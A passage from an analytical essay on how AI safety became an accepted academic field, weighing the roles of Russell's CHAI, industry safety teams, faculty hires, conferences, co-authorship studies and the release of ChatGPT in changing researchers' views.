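CHAI eventually supplied people to the laboratories. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's safety team, did his doctorate at CHAI. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the first papers on assistance games and the off switch, had joined the team's leadership by October 2024. A Google DeepMind recruitment notice lists four leaders, with Legg as executive sponsor. The four include Shah, Dragan and Allan Dafoe, who came from Bostrom's institute.

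Because of these moves, part of the team's effect on academic acceptance was an effect of the agenda, but the moves came late. Google DeepMind staff said in 2024 that the team had 30 to 50 people, after growing by 39 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent so far in 2024. These figures imply that it had only about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, when most of the recorded change in researchers' opinion had already happened. Dragan's move came too late to have caused that change, and Shah joined several years after the first team had formed.

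Joint papers provide little further evidence of Berkeley's influence. The 2017 paper had six authors, three at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues find surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, although they note that researchers constantly move between the two. Such moves and informal advice can spread ideas without producing a joint paper. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say their team advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. The team also released tools that let researchers elsewhere examine the inside of one of Google's open models.

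Without the agenda, DeepMind and OpenAI would probably still have set up safety teams at about the same time. Their founders were already concerned, Bostrom's institute and Google Brain could supply staff, and there was already research on learning from human preferences. Anthropic grew out of OpenAI and would probably have existed too. The later team at Google DeepMind might have had different leaders and somewhat different interests. So during the period when academic opinion changed, the industry teams were mainly a cause of the change independent of the agenda.

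### Did companies narrow the subject?

Strauss and colleagues criticise company research for concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, while neglecting what happens when people use them. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, while the companies published 8. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study harm caused by their own products, and that a philosophy focused on existential risk leads researchers to concentrate on the model itself. Other researchers cite company papers so often that these priorities could influence what academics regard as safety.

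The figures show that companies had narrow research interests, but not that academics adopted them. Research on ethics and bias remained much more prominent at the universities. Universities also devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to the neglected areas, so company incentives can't fully explain the neglect. The counts are rough, since the search for medical papers used only words such as "hospital" and "clinician". Strauss and colleagues say that the concern with existential risk spread through company research and eventually reached academia through centres such as CHAI. But CHAI opened before most company safety research existed, so it can hardly have got its outlook from the companies.

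Ouyang and colleagues defend the companies' approach by arguing that working on current systems shows researchers which methods succeed and forces alignment research to keep up with machine learning. They admit that this doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but say that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. Their prompts also came mostly from OpenAI's customers, so the work was closer to everyday use than the earlier theory.

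Shah and Farquhar now make a similar argument. Their team used to avoid working on the immediate needs of Gemini, Google's main model, because these seemed a poor guide to future dangers. They now think current models are probably similar enough to future ones for improvements to carry over. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that implementing safety research within a company's competing constraints had become a bigger challenge than working out what research to do. That is a good reason for a company team to work on its own products, but it doesn't apply to universities, which don't face those constraints.

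The companies' success also narrowed the technical question Russell had raised. Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values in general. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. A student who first met alignment through InstructGPT would have learned how to train a model to satisfy such a group, but not why a machine should remain uncertain about what people want.

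## Academic posts and publication venues

A doctoral student with a good safety problem, a fellowship and an offer from DeepMind might still doubt that AI safety could support an academic career. An American department usually hires a new professor to cover a field, such as robotics or machine learning, and decides about six years later whether to keep her, based largely on her papers at selective conferences and letters from senior people in the field. If no department wants AI safety and the best conferences reject papers about it, a student who hopes to become a professor has good reason to work on something else, however important she thinks safety is.

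An appointment can also affect the field decades later, because professors train doctoral students and some of those students become professors. A few posts at the right universities in 2020 could therefore matter more to the field in 2040 than many papers.

The *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists "legitimacy building" as one of the centre's four goals in its dealings with other AI researchers. CHAI's members hoped that being open about wanting to reduce the risks of AI would make it easier for others to publish papers and write grant proposals on the subject.

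### Where CHAI's researchers found academic posts

CHAI's *Our People*, which lists the centre's members and alumni, includes 15 former doctoral students. Three are professors, five work at AI safety non-profits, six work at technology companies (four of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind), and one runs a firm called Hortus AI. The alumni section omits Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). Including her, 4 of 16 former doctoral students became professors, as did two of the three former postdocs and research fellows on the list, making six professors in total.

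| Name | At CHAI | University | Start | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | doctoral student | Stanford | 2017 | robotics and control |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | doctoral student | Princeton | 2020 | robotics and control |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | doctoral student | MIT | 2021 | alignment |
| Karthika Mohan | postdoc | Oregon State | 2021 | causal inference |
| Andrea Bajcsy | doctoral student | Carnegie Mellon | by 2023 | robotics |
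| Erdem Bıyık | postdoc | Southern California | 2023 | robotics |

CHAI (2020) gives the dates for Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, and CHAI (2021) reports Mohan's appointment. *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives a start date for Fisac at Princeton that is a year later, but CHAI announced in July 2020 that he was already there.

Only Hadfield-Menell clearly got his post for work on the agenda's central idea. As far as Russell and his staff knew in 2020, he was the first professor hired by a major university whose job talk focused on "misalignment risks and the new model". The "new model" is CHAI's name for building machines that are uncertain about people's preferences, so the claim does not rule out earlier hires who worked on alignment in other ways.

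Four of the other five work mainly in robotics. A robotics committee has good reasons to hire someone who studies how a machine can work out what the person next to it wants, even if the committee has no opinion about superintelligence. Control engineers had also used the word "safety" for decades to mean keeping a system, such as an aircraft, within limits it must never cross. Mohan's main subject was causal inference, which she studied under Judea Pearl, a founder of the field, before she came to Berkeley. CHAI lists AI safety third among her interests.

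### How much CHAI changed these careers

Sadigh would very probably have become a professor without Russell's campaign. She began her doctorate in Shankar Sastry's laboratory in 2012, two years before Russell's first essay on the subject, and came into contact with CHAI by working with Anca Dragan. CHAI may have had more influence on what she studied. Russell counts 33 of her 44 papers between July 2016 and 2020 as directly related to CHAI's research goals, but this count is generous, since it includes work on a robot arm for people with disabilities and a paper on traffic congestion.

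The evidence of influence is better for Fisac. He became interested in CHAI's work when he attended Russell's course on human-compatible AI in 2016, and he later wrote two papers on assistance games. By the same generous standard, 12 of his 21 papers between then and 2020 concern CHAI's goals. Most of the others deal with what Russell calls "more classical notions of safe AI systems". Princeton appointed him in electrical engineering, so the course seems to have given him a new subject without preventing him from having a career in control engineering.

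Fisac's case suggests how the technical part of the agenda could have helped. A student who wrote about assistance games could publish at a robotics conference and apply for a robotics job. MIRI's papers on the shutdown problem offered no such route because they used a kind of logic and decision theory that few computer science departments were hiring for.

These appointments don't explain much of the change in researchers' opinions. Hadfield-Menell started at MIT too late to have had much effect, in July 2021, less than a year before AI Impacts began its 2022 survey. Sadigh and Fisac had posts earlier, but anyone who noticed would have seen Stanford and Princeton hiring in robotics rather than AI safety. The change in opinion more likely helped Hadfield-Menell get his job than the reverse.

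The appointees have since begun to train a second generation of researchers. Bıyık completed his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, then went to Berkeley as a postdoc and later to the University of Southern California. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum at MIT, and Yocum joined CHAI as a doctoral student in 2024. This effect grows slowly, but it would be hard to attribute to chatbots.

CHAI also appears to have attracted students to Berkeley. In 2020, the committee that chose doctoral students for Berkeley's AI laboratory saw more applicants mention CHAI, and a record six new students joined the centre that autumn. Several CHAI professors sat on the committee, so they knew what applicants wrote, but they also had a reason to notice mentions of CHAI. Some of these applicants would presumably have worked on AI safety elsewhere if CHAI had not existed.

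### What the placements leave out

Successful people are much easier to trace than those who gave up. CHAI announces a professorship at MIT, but no list would include a student who decided in 2017 that AI safety was too risky and wrote a thesis on image compression instead. The placements therefore can't show how risky it was to choose AI safety. Measuring that would require following students who began with an interest in the subject, including those who changed their minds, and comparing them with similar students in another field.

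The proportion of CHAI's alumni who became professors also does not measure how willing universities were to hire them. Most people who earn an American doctorate in computer science go into industry, so a fifth or a quarter is not obviously low. Some alumni may have applied for academic jobs and failed to get one, while others may never have wanted one. Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks lead their own safety organisations, which may have suited them better than an academic career.

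The list also includes people Russell did not supervise. Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell advised Olivia Watkins, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths advised Vael Gates. Russell errs in counting six students who completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Their listed employers include Oregon State, but that post went to Mohan, a postdoc who already had a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles.

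Jobs outside universities may have done more than professorships to make a doctorate in AI safety a reasonable career risk. Twelve of the 15 alumni went to companies or safety non-profits, and by the early 2020s a student who did not get an academic post could expect a well-paid job in the same field. The laboratories and philanthropists who created these jobs therefore deserve part of the credit for making the subject less risky to study.

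### Professors who came by other routes

If universities hired safety researchers whose careers did not depend on CHAI, AI safety could have gained academic posts without the beneficial AI agenda. Jacob Steinhardt is the best example. He did his doctorate at Stanford, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and was on Berkeley's faculty by 2020, before Hadfield-Menell started at MIT. CHAI's page lists his research under robustness, reward hacking and scalable alignment, which are much closer to the list in *Concrete Problems* than to assistance games.

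David Krueger trained in deep learning in Montreal, became a professor at Cambridge in 2021, and has since returned to Montreal. He says he aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI systems out of human control, so his work is narrow AI safety by any definition. Zhijing Jin, at Toronto, studies causal reasoning in language models and the safety of systems in which several models interact.

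CHAI lists all three as affiliates, and Krueger wrote a long report on existential risk with CHAI's Andrew Critch. It is hard to find a professor of AI safety with no tie to CHAI, because the centre kept adding them as affiliates. It had 18 affiliated academics in 2020, added eight over the next year and a half, and added four more in the year to April 2023, according to Russell. It also invited outsiders such as David Duvenaud of Toronto to its seminar. But a tie that began after someone's appointment can't have caused it, so the relevant evidence is where these people trained. Neither Steinhardt nor Krueger did a doctorate under Russell.

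The two routes crossed at Oregon State. Tom Dietterich had taught there since the 1980s and built up its AI group long before the open letter. Alex Turner wrote his doctoral thesis on alignment there, but he was also an intern at CHAI and later a research fellow. Mohan arrived from CHAI in 2021. Without the agenda, Oregon State would still have had a leading robustness researcher, but perhaps less work on the dangers of very capable machines.

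Other professors took up safety after a university hired them for something else. New York University appointed Sam Bowman to work on computational linguistics, and Carnegie Mellon hired Zico Kolter years before he became known for defences against adversarial examples. Tenured professors can change subject without a hiring committee's approval. This route may have brought more senior people into broad AI safety than new appointments did. It also depends less on CHAI, since specialists in language models can take up safety after seeing the models fail.

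### Job advertisements

A job advertisement is better evidence of what an employer wanted than an appointment is. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a one-year research position at CHAI, with "AI Safety" in the job title and a salary of $124,200 to $156,000. This shows that Berkeley used the term officially, but CHAI was founded to study AI safety and would naturally hire people to do so. An advertisement for a tenure-track professor of AI safety from a department with no such centre would be much stronger evidence of acceptance, because the department would be committing its own money for decades.

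The academic job market also makes recent hiring hard to interpret. When the University of Chicago announced the posts its computer science graduates had obtained for 2025, it described that year's market as particularly challenging. If few departments were hiring, a shortage of AI safety posts would not show that they rejected the subject. A better measure would be safety's share of all new AI posts, counted from the same departments every year.

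AI safety has become an ordinary specialty among students, at least at Berkeley. When the university's AI research laboratory introduced its new doctoral graduates in June 2026, it listed AI safety among their fields, alongside robotics, computer vision and language models (BAIR, 2026). Berkeley is where one would most expect this, because CHAI is part of the laboratory.

### Professors who left

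Some of the academics who gave AI safety standing in universities have since left academia, at least temporarily. Bowman moved from New York University to Anthropic, and Dragan joined Google DeepMind. Governments have also recruited professors. The British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI) hired "top professors from Cambridge and Oxford" in its first 11 weeks, according to AISI's *First Progress Report*.

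Such moves take supervisors away from students and leave fewer senior people to write references or sit on hiring committees. They can also make the subject more attractive by showing students that its professors are in demand. Some people come back or never leave completely, so a count of departures alone would overstate the academic loss. Abbeel, for example, has been a Berkeley professor since 2008 and worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

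### Workshops, conferences and tracks

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Alongside its main programme, a large conference hosts dozens of workshops, which usually last a day and which anyone can propose. Workshops are an easy way to bring people together, but hiring committees give full weight only to papers in the main programme and little to workshop papers. Some conferences also run special tracks, with their own reviewers, for subjects they want to encourage.

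The table shows when AI safety gained each of these and who was responsible. Much of the information about what Russell and his students did up to 2020 comes from his 2020 report.

| Date | Venue | Organiser or sponsor | Part played by the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Workshop on AI and ethics, at AAAI | AAAI | none known |
| 2015, 2017, 2019 | Beneficial AI meetings | Future of Life Institute | Russell co-chaired them |
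| 2016 | Safety and ethics workshops, at AAAI and IJCAI | various | Russell sat on committees |
| 2016, 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at NeurIPS and ICML | Hadfield-Menell and others | Russell's student organised it |
| 2017 onwards | CHAI's annual workshop | CHAI | direct |
| 2018 onwards | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery | Russell sat on committees in 2018 and 2019 |
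| 2018, by Russell's dating | Aligned AI, at NeurIPS | Hadfield-Menell | Russell's student organised it |
| 2019 onwards | SafeAI at AAAI, AISafety at IJCAI | mostly safety engineers | CHAI students and interns helped |
| 2022 | ML Safety Workshop, at NeurIPS | Hendrycks and others | a CHAI alumnus organised it |
| 2022 | Provably Safe and Beneficial AI | CHAI, with NSF money | direct |
| 2023 onwards | Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) | IEEE, the engineers' society | none known |
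| 2023 onwards | Special track on safe and robust AI | AAAI | none known |
| 2025 | Special track on AI alignment | AAAI | none known |
| 2025 onwards | Conference on safe and ethical AI | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Russell leads the association |

AI safety had a place at a large AI conference before Russell's campaign could have arranged one. In January 2015, the month of the open letter, MIRI's researchers presented the shutdown problem, which concerns machines that resist being switched off, at the AAAI workshop on ethics. The organisers must have planned the workshop during the previous year, though few machine learning researchers would have attended.

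The agenda's contribution is clearest at the machine learning conferences between 2016 and 2018. Hadfield-Menell, then a student, organised workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, where few people went to hear about AI safety, and gave the first a title that any engineer could support. Others might have done the same, since *Concrete Problems* came out in the same year as the first workshop and several of its authors had the contacts to propose one. But the record of who did the work gives more reason to credit Russell's group here than in most other channels.

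AIES and SaTML would probably exist without Russell. AAAI's leaders had been interested in the social effects of AI since their 2009 panel, and they had a partner in the Association for Computing Machinery. SaTML grew out of research on security and adversarial examples, which began independently of the agenda. Many of the organisers of SafeAI and AISafety were specialists in industrial safety, who certify things such as trains and medical devices. Russell sat on a committee for another of these specialists' meetings, the First International Workshop on AI Safety Engineering, and his student Rachel Freedman helped choose papers for AISafety in 2020. This suggests that CHAI supported the specialists' efforts but did not start them.

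AI ethics got its own conference at about the same speed. Moritz Hardt and others founded a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2014, and a conference on the same subjects, now called FAccT, followed in 2018. A new subject could evidently go from a first workshop to a conference in about four years if it had enough keen researchers and a problem that people could see in real systems.

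### Why CHAI avoided a conference of its own

By 2021, AI safety had regular workshops but no independent conference. The lack of one doesn't necessarily mean that academics still didn't accept AI safety, because CHAI didn't want its work confined to a separate venue. Russell writes that the new model must become the normal approach in mainstream AI and not remain within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI and the main conference on human-robot interaction. A thriving conference for safety researchers alone might even have been a sign that this strategy was failing.

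Russell believes that these papers "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI". This is plausible because a reviewer who accepts a safety paper learns that such papers can meet the usual standard, and a student can cite the acceptance to a doubtful supervisor. But the statement comes from a progress report that donors were likely to read, and it does not compare these papers with those by other groups.

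CHAI's direct contribution was limited. Its researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, or about 36 a year. At twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, an average of about 480 a year. Even if every CHAI paper had appeared at these conferences and counted as safety, CHAI's output would have been about 8 per cent of that average. Its share may have been larger in 2020 and 2021, when there were fewer safety papers than later. Still, most of the people who wrote the safety papers worked elsewhere, so any larger effect CHAI had must have come through example and training.

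CHAI reached researchers through its annual workshop. Attendance grew from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the meeting was online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, but it would be more persuasive from a broader group. CHAI chose participants from recommendations by past attendees, so most already cared about existential risk. The workshop may have changed which safety problems participants studied more often than it persuaded sceptics to start working on safety.

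In October 2022, CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, with money from NSF. 51 people came to Berkeley for a weekend to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could prove safe. They included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, and people from industry and government. NSF was willing to use Russell's phrase "provably safe and beneficial" for one of its events even before OpenAI released ChatGPT, less than eight weeks later.

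### Do new tracks create interest or follow it?

AAAI introduced its track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 conference and its alignment track for 2025. Both came after the large rise in support for safety research in the surveys, and the alignment track also came after chatbots made alignment a commercial concern. Organisers add a track when they expect enough good papers to fill it, so growing interest more likely led to the tracks than the reverse. A track could then increase interest further, because authors know that reviewers who understand the subject will read their papers.

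One could separate the two effects by counting safety submissions to the same conference before and after the track opened. If the number was already rising and kept rising at the same rate, the track probably did little. If it jumped, some of the increase might still be ordinary robustness papers that researchers moved to a track where they were more likely to be accepted. The count would need to include rejected papers as well as published ones, since submissions on a subject can increase without reviewers approving of it more.

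Topic lists have the same problem. Researchers choose a subject area from a list when they submit a paper, which helps the organisers find reviewers. For 2025, ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, put alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and social questions into a single area. This shows that its organisers regarded alignment as a normal subject for a paper. But the area does not separate researchers who care about machines escaping human control from those who care about biased hiring software, and neither the safety nor the ethics community could claim it as its own achievement.

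The IASEAI conference deliberately joins safety and ethics, and it is the most direct product of Russell's campaign among the recent venues because he heads the association that runs it. It is also the least useful for explaining why academics accepted AI safety, since it only began in 2025. Roytburg and Miller welcome it as an attempt to unify safety and ethics, but observe that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

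### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller's co-author network shows whether papers at ethics venues reflect acceptance of safety researchers or the success of different people. They scored each author by the keywords in their papers, then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. In this network, 83.1 per cent of ties joined people in the same group. About 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers.

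The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because each tie between the groups counts only once in the total but is included in both groups' figures. For example, if there were 100 ties between safety researchers, 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the groups, safety researchers would have 136 ties, 73.5 per cent of them with each other, and ethics researchers would have 113, about 68 per cent of them with each other. Of all 213 ties, 177, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a group. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, and the groups were about equal in size, only about half of the ties would be within a group.

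These invented numbers reproduce all three published percentages almost exactly, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller counted only two groups. But they classified 2,328 of the 4,564 authors as matching both kinds of keywords. Presumably they either left these people out or assigned each to the nearer side. If they left them out, they omitted about half of the network, including the people most likely to work with both communities, and the 83.1 per cent figure would overstate the true separation.

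Their claim that contact depends on a small elite also needs some qualification. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write many papers with many others, which is common throughout science.

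Other measures still show a division between safety and ethics researchers. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. Ethics conferences were thus largely the work of people outside AI safety, and their success is not good evidence that academics accepted narrow AI safety. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship would miss people who read and cite each other without working together. Their data also begin in 2020, after the workshops that Russell's students organised.

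### What the conferences accepted as safety

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, provides a check on Roytburg and Miller's categories. In a 2026 version of their data, a language model had classified each paper by whether its main contribution was to ethics or safety. *Whose Safety?* matched 4,317 papers with this data by title and reclassified them using a narrower definition of safety, which put robustness, verification and explainability in a separate class called reliability.

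| New class | Of 2,091 papers first classed as ethics | Of 1,882 papers first classed as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics but not about safety. Almost a third of the supposed safety papers were general machine learning that used similar words. *Whose Safety?* classifies "conservative" reinforcement learning, for instance, as general machine learning, although the name suggests a safety method. Agreement was 96.6 per cent at FAccT but only 37.3 per cent at NeurIPS, so disagreement is greatest at the conferences that matter most for a career in machine learning.

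If the same proportions applied to the 2,874 papers in Roytburg and Miller's earlier count, only about 785 would be safety papers in the narrower sense, or 0.8 per cent of everything the twelve conferences published. Including reliability papers would raise the total to roughly 1,700. These figures are rough because the two versions of the data differ. A paper on assistance games could also have been classified as general machine learning if it was mainly about learning preferences.

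CHAI's strategy makes that last mistake more likely. Its students succeeded at general conferences partly by presenting safety research as robotics or reinforcement learning, and a classifier based only on how papers describe themselves will often label their work that way too. Hiring records have the same problem, since they list Fisac as an electrical engineer. A count of safety papers or safety professors would therefore miss more of the strategy's effect the better the strategy worked.

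## What large language models changed

The number of AI safety papers jumped in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within months, millions of people had seen how a capable machine behaves when its makers can't fully control it. Large language models might therefore have made AI safety an academic subject even if Russell had never written about it. Or the models may have had such a quick effect because his campaign had already supplied people and ideas for others to turn to.

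### How language models could have done it alone

Before language models, the usual examples of AI going wrong involved imaginary robots, simple video games and altered photographs. A language model's failures are much easier to find. A historian could ask ChatGPT about her own subject and see it cite a book that didn't exist. A computer scientist who had never read Russell could see that OpenAI had tried to prevent this and had only partly succeeded.

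University groups also gained models to experiment on. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own service, so outsiders could test its answers but not look inside it. From 2023, Meta and other companies published the trained parameters of capable models, which anyone with suitable hardware could retrain or examine. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio warns that someone could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious ends at almost no cost and with very little data. For the same reason, a doctoral student can afford to study how easily a model's safety training can be removed.

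Companies needed models that follow instructions. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a customer's question with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the internet. RLHF made models usable as assistants, and its commercial success created jobs for people who understood alignment methods.

These pressures alone would probably have made broad AI safety respectable. They explain the acceptance of narrow AI safety less well, because someone can want chatbots to stop citing books that don't exist and still think it absurd that a chatbot might escape human control. If language models made that danger credible, they probably did so by succeeding at things researchers had thought were decades away.

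### What researchers said they lacked in early 2022

In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, including 92 chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. (CHAI lists Gates as a former doctoral student.) Of these researchers, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

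They disagreed about whether highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and whether this is dangerous. Some thought engineers would catch such faults in testing. Others expected ordinary progress in AI to solve the problem, or pointed out that people have alignment problems too.

Gates asked people whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. That proportion is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities, or said they would need to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

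Language models later produced unwanted behavior that researchers could reproduce, and companies paid well for people who could fix it. Assistance games had offered specific research questions since 2016, yet people with some interest in alignment were still looking for one in 2022. They may not have heard of the Berkeley papers, or may have found nothing in them that suited their skills. Either way, the technical part of Russell's agenda had not reached much of machine learning.

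But the interviews also suggest that people could change their minds without seeing ChatGPT. Gates contacted the participants again five to six months later, before ChatGPT was released. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Some may have said this to be polite to their interviewer. Still, an argument from someone who was not a famous professor seems to have changed many people's beliefs.

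Some participants did not know how far AI systems had progressed, although GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and a half. That makes GPT-3 a less likely cause of the improvement in researchers' opinion before August 2022.

### From ChatGPT to the International AI Safety Report

Concern about language models moved from laboratories to governments within a year:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
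- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute publishes a call for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems.
- **30 May 2023:** Hundreds of AI scientists and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes.
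- **January 2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **February 2026:** The second edition appears.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it was released, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, and over 100 of the signatories were AI professors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that signatories wrote standard textbooks on AI (Russell and Norvig), deep learning (Goodfellow and Bengio) and reinforcement learning (Andrew Barto).

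Signers of the statement had to agree to much more than signers of the 2015 letter, which never mentioned extinction. Horvitz, who had conceded in a 2014 memo that such fears might be unwarranted, signed both. But the statement doesn't mention any particular research, so signing it didn't imply support for assistance games or any other technical method.

The Center for AI Safety hoped its *Statement on AI Risk* would change what people felt able to say. According to its introduction, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share those concerns. Russell's open letter had worked in much the same way for AI safety in the broad sense.

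People connected with Russell's agenda supplied only a few of the statement's several hundred signatures. Russell, Dragan and Fisac signed, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, is on CHAI's list of former doctoral students. The New York Times named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before any academic. But Hinton and Bengio, two founders of deep learning and the two most cited computer scientists, probably influenced other academics most by signing. How much the agenda contributed to the statement's academic authority therefore depends mainly on why those two signed.

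The *International AI Safety Report* gave academics an official role in advising governments. Bengio was commissioned to lead it in November 2023. The online publication Obsolete calls it the first significant attempt to create something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for AI. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

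Of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, 17 gave a university as their affiliation. They included Russell, Hinton, Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has often criticised exaggerated claims about AI. The advisers did not have to agree with everything in the edition, so their involvement shows that they took it seriously but does not show that they agreed about the danger.

The 2026 edition discusses eight kinds of risk and gives loss of control about eight pages, slightly more than any other. In 2009 the AAAI panel had thought that this subject mostly called for reassuring the public. The comparison slightly overstates the prominence of narrow AI safety, because Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered.

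### What moved Bengio and Hinton

By Bengio's account, Russell and ChatGPT played different parts in his change of mind. He read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He writes that it made him more aware of a possible existential risk and that he understood its arguments intellectually, but that reading it "had not changed my fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good path.

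He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he had several reasons to continue his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then. He also thought such advanced systems would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so it seemed hard to design safety mechanisms for them in advance.

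When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers and took them as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language had made a stronger impression on him than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, although he thought its design had probably not changed fundamentally. He had been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap, and he realized that human-level AI could come much sooner than he had assumed. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

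His concern grew during the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the call for a pause. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Fortune (2023) reported that he had spoken for years about more immediate risks, including job losses, automated weapons and biased data. He therefore already believed that AI needed some regulation before he began to fear losing control of it.

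Bengio credits Russell with making him aware of the danger and the new models with convincing him that it might be close. If he needed both to change course, it makes little sense to ask which contributed more, but Russell's contribution was easier to replace. In 2023 Bengio could have learned the argument from Bostrom's book or from David Krueger, who had trained in Montreal and whom he thanks in his account. Probably only a highly capable machine would have changed his estimate of how close the danger was so quickly. Russell's book may have saved him some months of reading, and perhaps helped him see sooner what GPT-4 implied.

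Bengio later gave the book less prominence. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that about three years earlier he had "started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks" from very powerful AI. In his earlier account, he had understood the arguments in 2019 but looked the other way. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since he wrote it within months of changing his mind and it is less flattering to him.

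Bengio's account also helps reconcile the surveys with the public drama of 2023. Before ChatGPT, he thought existential risk deserved attention and approved of other people studying it, but saw no need to change his own work. Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2022 seem to have held a similar position. If so, Russell and others had won much agreement by then, and language models later made some of those who agreed feel they had to act. The survey questions about importance would not have detected that change.

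In an interview with WNYC Studios, Bengio described the people who had foreseen the danger as a "marginal group". He said most AI researchers had expected something as competent as ChatGPT to be 10 or 20 years away, and human-level intelligence perhaps 50.

Hinton's concern also grew after ChatGPT's release, according to Fortune. Bengio describes a May 2023 talk in Cambridge where Hinton argued that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people because of their hardware. Digital computers calculate exactly, and one model can pass what it has learned to another many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second.

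Hinton's argument doesn't depend on Russell's point about badly specified objectives, which suggests that a leading scientist could become worried for a different reason. But it explains only why machines might become more capable than people. To conclude that they would be dangerous, Hinton also needed a reason to think they might use their abilities against people's interests, and Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all offered one.

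Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, came to the opposite conclusion. He had signed the 2015 letter and saw the same models, but said that existing AI systems posed no catastrophic risk. Exposure to both the agenda and ChatGPT was evidently not enough to convince everyone.

### How computer scientists spoke in 2026

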